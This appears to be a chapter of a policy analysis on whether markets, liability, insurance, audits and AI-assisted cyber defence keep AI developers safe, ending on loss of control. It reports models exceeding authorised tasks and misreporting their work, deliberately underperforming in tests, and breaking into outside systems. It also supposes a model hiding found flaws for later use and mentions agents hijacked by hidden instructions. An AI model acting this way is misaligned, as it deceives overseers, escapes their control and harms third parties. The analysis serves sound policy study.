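Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that rewards safety. When they compared four companies in 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold the unit two years later. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expanded more aggressively than Waymo. California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

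Tesla is the unresolved case. Critics had often accused it of using customers as beta testers, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it remained to be seen how much this would cost the company. In August 2025, two months after Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Texas, a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The award was large for one accident but small for a company of Tesla's size.

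Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped companies succeed commercially, and the fall of Cruise supports them. But four companies make a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and a very rich owner. In addition, a regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off the road before customers had much chance to abandon them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful. The threat of losing a permit may have mattered more than that, because losing one could cost a company far more than the damages from a single injury.

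They contrast cars with social media, where the algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI that critics blame for many social problems. Competition made matters worse, since TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Investigators can usually find out why a car hit someone, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. It is harder to tell how much one company's algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression after years of scrolling, and researchers still dispute how harmful these products are. Car makers have also had a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

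Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A coding agent that deletes a database is like a car crash, because the owner knows at once what happened. A chatbot that gradually makes doctors worse at diagnosis is more like social media. The gradual loss of human influence through delegation is also more like social media, since no single product causes it.

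Even an obvious failure may not drive users away if it doesn't harm them. The AI Futures Project cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, and most of the people who returned to Grok afterward had lost nothing because of it.

### How competition changes the decision

Competition can make a developer ship early even if it bears most of the damage from its own accidents. Suppose two developers each face the decision described above, and each bears 80% of that damage. If only one of them waits, it also loses $50 million of business to the other. The table shows how much better or worse off a developer is than if both had shipped immediately.

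| | Its rival waits | Its rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | $20 million better off | $30 million worse off |
| The developer ships | $50 million better off | No change |

Each developer makes $30 million more by shipping than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore ship, although each would be $20 million better off if both waited. A rule that made both wait would leave them richer and everyone else safer, which helps explain why AI executives sometimes ask for regulation.

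Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races happen but think regulators can deal with them one sector at a time. They worry more about companies racing to deploy AI than to develop better models. They see less reason to expect races between countries, because a country's accidents mostly harm that country. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. Accidents at power stations produced a public backlash that held the technology back in many countries.

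They acknowledge that a government might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI. President Trump came closer to this in 2026, when he refused to slow AI down for fear of losing ground to China. But he was mainly defending AI development, and there is still little evidence that governments are competing to deploy AI carelessly outside the military.

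### Losses too large for any company to pay

A law could make developers responsible for all the damage they cause, but it couldn't make them pay more than they have. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's analysis of its stock-market prospectus (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). An accident that did $1 trillion of damage, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, would cost more than seven times that amount.

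Shareholders could also lose the value of the company in a disaster. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so its owners have a lot to lose. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a $1 trillion accident would bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would only reduce a $5 trillion accident to $1 trillion.

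The incentive disappears for the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who foresaw human extinction could not profit from it, so a share price is a poor guide to that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They imagine an AI agent that runs on almost every consumer device and destroys the data on all of them. Its maker going out of business afterwards would do little to make up for the harm. They propose preventing any one company from becoming so dominant. That would limit the damage from one faulty product, but smaller developers also have less money to pay for an accident. If an escaped system from a small company could do as much harm as one from a large company, dividing up the market would weaken this particular incentive.

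### Reliability and rare disasters

Customers reward reliability because they notice when a product lacks it. Safety against rare disasters is much harder for them to observe. Suppose an AI agent makes an ordinary $100 mistake in one task out of 100 and causes a $10 billion disaster in one out of a billion. The mistakes cost an average of $1 per task, while the disasters cost an average of $10.

A customer that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month will see about ten ordinary mistakes a month, but would wait more than 80,000 years, on average, to see a disaster. It will therefore choose between products by comparing their ordinary mistakes, although disasters do ten times as much damage. With 10,000 such customers, the developer could expect a disaster about once every eight years. But that is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models every few months, and a manager deciding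 whether to delay this month's release will probably never see the accident that the delay would have prevented.

Making a product more reliable sometimes makes it safer too. An agent that misreports what it has done is annoying to work with and would be difficult to supervise in a crisis. But customers also like agents that keep trying when a task is difficult, and persistence can be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept looking for a way to pass tests that were too hard for them. They would have been less dangerous if they had given up sooner, but also less useful.

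### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to make this trade-off in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

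Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", or less inclined to ease off when a task became difficult. Customers would have liked this improvement, but OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and better control, and it chose control. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

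The decision fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction quite well. A business that gives an agent access to its files will soon notice if the agent exceeds its instructions and lies about it. But OpenAI had other concerns besides its customers. It had just paused some of its training after a breach, and its models' behaviour was already attracting public and official scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

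Other releases also limited the cancellation's commercial damage to OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after the news about Astra broke, and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI therefore went seven weeks without a new version of its most capable model, but still had new products to sell.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a critical rating for cybersecurity risk. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a high rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. These ratings measure a model's abilities, so they don't show that the release was careless. But these abilities would matter most in a rare disaster, and some customers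 will see them as reasons to buy. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will hold back a product that disobeys its users, but weaker evidence that it will hold back an obedient one whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and its prospectus

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

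This is what we would expect from the example of two developers, because a company loses more by waiting when it has a close rival. Anthropic could reply that a unilateral pause would achieve little if a less careful company took its place. That may be true, but it also means the promise was weakest when competition was strongest, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it more freedom than most companies to put safety before profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore accept a costly delay, but the duty to balance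 these interests doesn't require it.

Anthropic's prospectus describes commercial pressure both for and against safety measures. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that a harmful incident could lose the company customers and revenue, and that it can't guarantee the rest of the industry will adopt similar safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports another warning, that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position. Mowshowitz infers in thezvi that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

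Anthropic later postponed pretraining by about six weeks. This is compatible with the weaker policy, because a delay of that length would not necessarily make the company lose its place in the market.

### Did customers leave after the incidents?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That was 47% more than the $11.56 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives for the previous quarter. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

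Growth did slow from the second quarter, when the first-half total implies that revenue rose by about 145%. But Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the products. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, buyers respond quickly to quality, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires, but not noticeably to breaches that harm someone else.

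Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). The warning didn't deter investors either. Anthropic reportedly received orders for six times as many shares as it was offering (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

None of this shows that the incidents cost Anthropic no revenue, because nobody knows how much it would have earned without them. Customers may also have rewarded the company for being open about them. And the breaches took place during tests, so they gave customers little reason to expect the same from the released products. A serious accident at a paying customer would be a better test of the prediction.

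### Rules that change what companies pay for

Governments can make developers bear more of the cost of accidents, or make them pay for precautions before an accident happens.

| Rule | What it makes the company pay for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damage that victims can trace to it | It can't pay more than it has |
| Insurance | Expected damage, through premiums | Cover is tiny compared with the possible losses |
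| Mandatory audits | Outside inspection, whether or not anything goes wrong | Auditors find only what they can test for |
| EU fines | Breaking a rule, even if nobody is hurt | The maximum depends on past turnover, not on the danger |
| White House accord | Damage to its reputation if it breaks its word | There is no legal penalty |

The effect of liability depends on what victims have to prove. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected damage it prevents. The $60 million delay would pass this test because it prevents $100 million of expected damage, so a developer that skipped it would have to pay for an accident. But a court would need to know that the delay would have cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that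 anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so the court doesn't need those probabilities. Victims still have to prove that the AI system caused their loss.

National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility is divided when a developer, an evaluation company and a customer each control part of a system. If each bore a third of the damage, the delay would save each one only about $33 million. None would pay $60 million for it alone, even though it would save them about $100 million together. Contracts can solve this by making one company responsible or by sharing the cost of precautions. But contracts can't make the companies account for harm to a stranger whose computers the agent attacks, unless the law also gives that stranger a claim.

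**Insurance.** An insurer can reward precautions before any accident by charging careful developers less. Insurers also often test an AI product before covering it, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes these tests as a de facto audit. But cover can be too small for the largest developers. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions.

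With $50 million of cover, cutting the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would lower the expected claim, and so roughly the premium, by only $500,000. Cover would have to reach $6 billion, 120 times that limit, before a lower premium could justify the $60 million delay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurance can also fall short in less extreme cases, as when Anthropic's policies did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

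Insurers are meanwhile withdrawing cover for some AI risks. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American business liability policies. Some specialised AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude systems that the customer can't explain. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls on the government to help create a stronger insurance market to speed up adoption. But the retreat may have a benefit, because a company that has to bear the losses from its own AI agents has more reason to limit what they can do.

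Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. If developers got this protection free, taxpayers would bear more of the damage and developers would have less reason to wait. The government could avoid this by charging riskier developers more, but it would need a way to price disasters that haven't happened. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

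*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer funded by the frontier companies. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would have a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness, because it would help pay for their accidents. This addresses competition more directly than ordinary insurance does. The fund would still run out in a large enough disaster, and its members might all prefer lenient standards if most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

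**Mandatory audits.** Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is one example. An audit makes a developer pay for inspection in advance, so it doesn't depend on the developer surviving an accident or on victims tracing their losses. Customers and insurers can also learn from it things they couldn't find out themselves. An audit gives a stronger incentive if the developer has to repair serious faults before release, since a developer that only has to file a report may treat the audit as paperwork. Models can recognise tests, which makes them harder to audit, and auditors may go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them.

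**EU fines.** Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules, even if no accident has happened. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a fast-growing company, this can be far less than 3% of current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. That is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $184 million.

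Even so, a fine of that size could change some decisions. In the two-developer example, each developer makes $30 million more by shipping early, whatever the other does. A $138 million fine would remove that advantage if the chance of paying it were above about 22%. It would do little to deter a company that stood to lose its lead in the whole industry.

**The White House accord.** Six technology companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible, and a company might adopt them more readily if it expects its rivals to do the same. But the accord is voluntary, so a developer that breaks it risks only damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter rules later. In the two-developer example, that would keep a developer to the accord only if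 the reputational damage cost it more than $30 million. Anthropic's growth after disclosing its breaches gives little reason to expect customers to impose such a penalty, at least while the harm falls on other people.

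## Using AI for defence

Companies have the least financial reason to prevent accidents that would harm people who never bought their products. Those people can reduce the risk by making their own systems harder to break into. AI can help by searching software for vulnerabilities, flaws that would let an intruder read data or run commands without permission, so that the owners can repair them before anyone exploits them.

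Once the owner has repaired a flaw, neither a criminal nor an AI system that has escaped its developer's control can use it to turn capability into power, whatever that system's goals are. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect defences against misuse to protect people from misaligned AI as well. If they are right, governments can prepare for a loss of control without first agreeing on how likely it is.

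### Who gains more from a new capability?

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws, so testing how well it attacks doesn't show how releasing it would shift the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to track this balance separately in each field, and they think investment in defence can shift it.

Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of the development and had deeper access to the software under test. They admit that such transitions can be painful. When worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds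 could bring down leading shopping and search sites.

Fuzzing is a limited precedent because recent AI models can both find a crash and turn it into an attack, while a fuzzer leaves the second step to a skilled person.

Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can read their own source code, which an outsider often can't, and test their systems for weeks without hiding. An AI developer can also give them a new model before anyone else gets it.

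Defenders' handicaps come later in the process. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and test it, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Defenders also have to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. An attacker can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital may need months to approve it.

### How much a head start is worth

A simple model shows how these advantages and handicaps combine. Suppose a new AI model reveals every flaw in a set of programs, and attackers get an equally good model *L* months after defenders do. Repairs take *τ* months on average, and defenders repair the same fraction of the remaining flaws each week. When the attackers catch up, the share of flaws still open is:

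unrepaired share = e^(−*L*/*τ*)

| Head start (*L*) | Average repair time (*τ*) | Still open when attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 26% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 51% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 72% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 51% |

Only the ratio of head start to repair time matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start. Restrictions on who gets a model can lengthen the head start, but only until a rival publishes something similar, whereas faster repair remains useful after that. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would match its best cybersecurity model within 6 to 12 months.

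Discovery matters too, since nobody can deliberately repair a flaw they haven't found. If defenders find only a share *d* of the flaws, the formula becomes:

unrepaired share = 1 − *d*(1 − e^(−*L*/*τ*))

If defenders have a four-month head start, find half the flaws and take 12 months to repair them, 86% of all the flaws will still be open when the head start ends. Finding every flaw would lower that to 72%, and more searching couldn't lower it further. Cutting the repair time to three months would lower it to 63%, even if defenders still found only half the flaws.

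One open flaw can be enough for an attacker. Even in the table's best case, if a network has ten flaws and each independently has a 26% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is about 95%. To get that below 10% with the same head start, the average repair would have to take less than four weeks. This is why security teams also rely on measures that don't depend on repairing everything, such as least privilege and a second check at login.

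### Project Glasswing

The largest test of giving defenders a head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic gave them an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

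Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and that several were finding them over ten times faster than before. Results from the Firefox web browser give a rough idea of how quickly the models improved. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview.

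Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain these projects, and repairs have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. In May, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for reports and patches (software repairs) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
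|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

These totals give a rough lower limit for *τ*. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the first 1,596 reports, 61% of those reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. In the model, that means an average repair time of at least 11 months. But Anthropic had sent many of the reports without checking them, at the maintainers' request. If half were false alarms, the lower limit falls to about three and a half months. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, which would lower the limit further.

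Anthropic's own figure, which sounds much better, presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. The company said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is the people needed to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people, asked it to send reports more slowly. Not all of Anthropic's reports were useful either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor.

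In November, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with the project's public ledger of individual flaws and could find only 217 marked as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's figure. In September, Garrity (2026) had found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck sells help deciding which flaws to repair first, so it benefits from doubts about raw totals, but the discrepancy comes from Anthropic's own records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

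The critics are right that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety. But the low patching rate also overstates the danger, because some of the unpatched reports describe harmless bugs.

### Daybreak and the AI Cyber Challenge

OpenAI's Daybreak programme puts more emphasis on repair. Its Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, pays experts to check each flaw and prepare a tested patch before a maintainer has to look at it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. The accepted patches amount to 24% of the issues, compared with under 2% of the possible flaws in Glasswing's open-source search. The projects volunteered and are far fewer than Glasswing's, so the comparison is biased in OpenAI's favour. Still, it makes sense that a maintainer would act sooner with a finished patch than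 with only a description of the problem.

Repairs are faster still when companies fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed between March and June. OpenAI's software marked about 500,000 more as fixed, but this is weaker evidence because nobody confirmed them individually.

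DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Writing a patch is therefore no longer the main obstacle to fixing many flaws. But nobody in the competition had to decide whether to trust a machine's patch in software that millions of people use.

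### Why a patch is not yet a repair

Glasswing's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the fix. Installing a fix can be hard. In November 2026, researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that organisations have to replace that software everywhere, including copies packaged inside other applications, and that common scanning tools won't find it. The details had also leaked, so the researchers published early and defenders lost part of their head start.

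A patch can even help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that uses AI to turn newly released patches into working attacks without human help. If this takes a day and organisations take an average of 30 days to install the patch, then by the same formula about 97% of them will still be exposed when the attack is ready.

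Organisations have a good reason to test patches before installing them. In April, a Microsoft security update made some servers restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). A hospital might reasonably fear a failed server more than a possible intruder. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers choose to install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them.

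### Are attackers pulling ahead?

AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models have to break into step by step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's early ranges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of these, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts, and that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 7 of 10. Sol failed to take over AISI's better-protected network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

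That last improvement came within 11 weeks. Over roughly the same period, Glasswing's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629. Patching would have to speed up a great deal to keep pace with models that improve this fast. But the two trends don't show that attackers are winning, because they measure different things and nobody was defending AISI's networks.

Records of real attacks are more reassuring. The previous week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, including nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. Yet only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued during the year had been added to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of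 exploited flaws was not growing from year to year.

One explanation is that attackers already have more ways in than they need. Stolen passwords still work, and a new flaw is worth the trouble only when easier methods fail. The list also misses attacks nobody has noticed. A group with suspected links to China used a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a fix was available.

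If attackers use about one catalogued flaw in 500, defenders can remove far more risk by repairing those flaws first than by working through the list in order. This approach suits defence against criminals, who tend to reuse methods that have worked. But an AI system that could try thousands of flaws with little effort might use ones that people had never bothered to exploit.

### Screening for biological threats

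Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI might explain how to make a dangerous virus, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order against known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious orders. Governments can track access to hazardous materials, and trusted experts can attempt the process with AI's help to find gaps in the controls. AI can also improve this screening by recognising a dangerous sequence that someone has altered to look harmless.

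These checks are useful whether the attacker got the idea from an AI system or a textbook. Defence is harder here than in software because there is usually no equivalent of a patch. A software company can write one repair and copy it to a billion devices, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, and then people have to take it. Defenders can also look for weaknesses in their own computers by attacking them, but they can't test their defences against a virus by releasing it.

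Screening also depends on the least careful supplier. Even if companies with 95% of the market check their orders, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't, or split an order among several companies so that no single part looks dangerous. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would achieve much more than further improving the best supplier's software. Small DNA-making machines could make such a requirement less effective, since their owners may not need to order DNA from anyone.

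Attackers face a corresponding difficulty because biology is slow and experiments fail. They can't copy a working virus over the internet. This gives governments more time to set up controls, but far less room for error if those controls fail.

### Do defences against misuse stop misaligned AI?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through weaknesses that a criminal could also have used. Fixing those weaknesses beforehand would have hindered both the agents and a criminal. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds for an AI system that has to break in from outside, through flaws that defenders have had time to find and fix.

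Using AI for defence is much less effective against a system that already has access. Repairing software does nothing about a password that the owner handed over, such as the credentials OpenAI's agents first used to exchange notes. Defences against dishonest employees, like the limits on the invoice-paying agent, are a better model for this problem than defences against burglars.

Defensive AI often needs access to the systems it protects. An agent that repairs software has to read the code and propose changes, and a faulty or malicious change could reach everyone who installs the next version. Human review protects against this, but it is also the bottleneck that companies most want to remove. If a company stops reviewing patches to cut its average repair time from three months to one, it gives outside attackers less time to exploit flaws but gives its own agent more power.

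Criminals might also hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Training against such attacks doesn't reliably help. Help Net Security describes research in which agents trained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

Defensive AI can also fail if it shares a fault with the system it is supposed to stop. Sharing the same abilities can help, because a defender who uses the attacker's model will tend to find the same flaws, but sharing the same goals would be dangerous. A misaligned model that found 10,000 flaws could report 9,900 of them and look extremely useful while keeping 100 for later. There is no public evidence that a model has done this in Glasswing or Daybreak. But GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed in some of OpenAI's tests without being detected, so a good record of finding flaws can't rule it out. Using models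 from several developers, along with fuzzers and other tools that have no goals, would make it harder for one model to hide flaws.

Defences against misuse work partly because trusted defenders can get a new model months before criminals do. If a developer's newest system escapes during training or testing, defenders have no such head start. In the repair-time model, *L* is then zero, and every flaw that only this system can find is still open. Most of the agents on the July message board ran on an unreleased model, so Hugging Face could not have used that model first to search for weaknesses in its own systems.

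Developers can recover some of the head start by having each new model look for flaws before giving it much autonomy. OpenAI did something similar during its September pause, when it had agents attack its own defences. This approach protects the developer's own network much better than anyone else's, and it works only if the new model is aligned enough to search honestly.

Better defence reduces the risk from misaligned systems that are about as capable as the models defenders already have. It offers much less protection against a far more capable system, and almost none against the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, because that doesn't require breaking into anything.

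### Who pays for the slowest defenders?

Organisations differ widely in how quickly they repair flaws, which an average repair time doesn't show. Suppose half of them take one month on average and the other half take 23, for an overall average of 12. After a four-month head start, the fast half has about 2% of its flaws left and the slow half has 84%, so 43% of all flaws remain. Doubling the speed of the fast half would lower that share only to 42%, while doubling the speed of the slow half would lower it to 36%.

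Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk. They call Glasswing and OpenAI's grants important but insufficient, and want public investment in AI-assisted security testing for these organisations. They would also extend bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products.

AI companies have made some of the most visible offers so far. In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion over six months for water systems, electricity networks, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source projects. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). OpenAI is working with an American information-sharing centre whose members include public hospitals and schools. The week after the promise,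 it offered verified government bodies, including state, local and tribal ones, half-price access to its main defensive service.

The programme includes training and technical support, but most small organisations lack staff more than they lack software. If 50,000 of them shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $20,000 in credits, which can't pay a technician or buy new equipment. SonicWall recently told customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls, and AI can't replace them for a school with no hardware budget. An organisation that uses its credits to find 500 flaws but has nobody to repair them is hardly safer, and it now has a list of those flaws that an intruder could steal and use.

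The problem will also last much longer than a six-month offer. Companies have a commercial reason to continue the offer for customers who will later pay, but a rural water utility may never pay. An attack on the utility would also harm the homes, hospitals and businesses it supplies, so most of the benefit of better security would go to them, which is the usual argument for public funding.

Governments could pay for repair teams shared by many small organisations. They could also require suppliers to support their products for longer and install security updates for customers who can't do it themselves. Suppliers would raise prices to cover some of the cost, but one supplier can repair a product for thousands of schools far more cheaply than each school can repair its own. Since AI has already made flaws cheap to find, the next dollar would probably reduce more risk if spent on fixing them.

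## Detecting and reversing a loss of control

Defenders won't repair every flaw before an AI system finds it, and a system that already has access may not need to exploit one. The last intervention point comes after prevention has failed, when people try to regain control before the damage becomes permanent. They have to notice the failure, identify its source, get the authority to act and interrupt the system while keeping essential services running. A weakness at one step can make the others useless, as when a government has an excellent shutdown plan but doesn't learn of an incident for three months.

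### Why prevention may eventually fail

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that people should prepare for a loss of control even if alignment research succeeds. They expect AI's usefulness, and competition to exploit it, to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a catalyst would be enough to cause a loss of control.

A pure malfunction could trigger a loss of control, and even an aligned system can malfunction. Stix and colleagues give the example of early GPT models that, when asked about a very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Developers often discover such faults only when they happen, so nobody could prove in advance that a system would never have one. Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability, every deployment risks a loss of control.

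The yearly odds that a malfunction causes a loss of control matter because they add up. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in 50 years is almost 40%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. A pure malfunction doesn't resist correction, so it should be easier to recover from than misalignment, provided the damage doesn't spread faster than people can act.

Stix and colleagues also describe "suspended" loss of control, in which the conditions for disaster exist but none has happened yet. A system might be accumulating resources unnoticed, or safeguards might be holding it back. People may not know which, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety.

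### How long the Medicare breach took to reach the government

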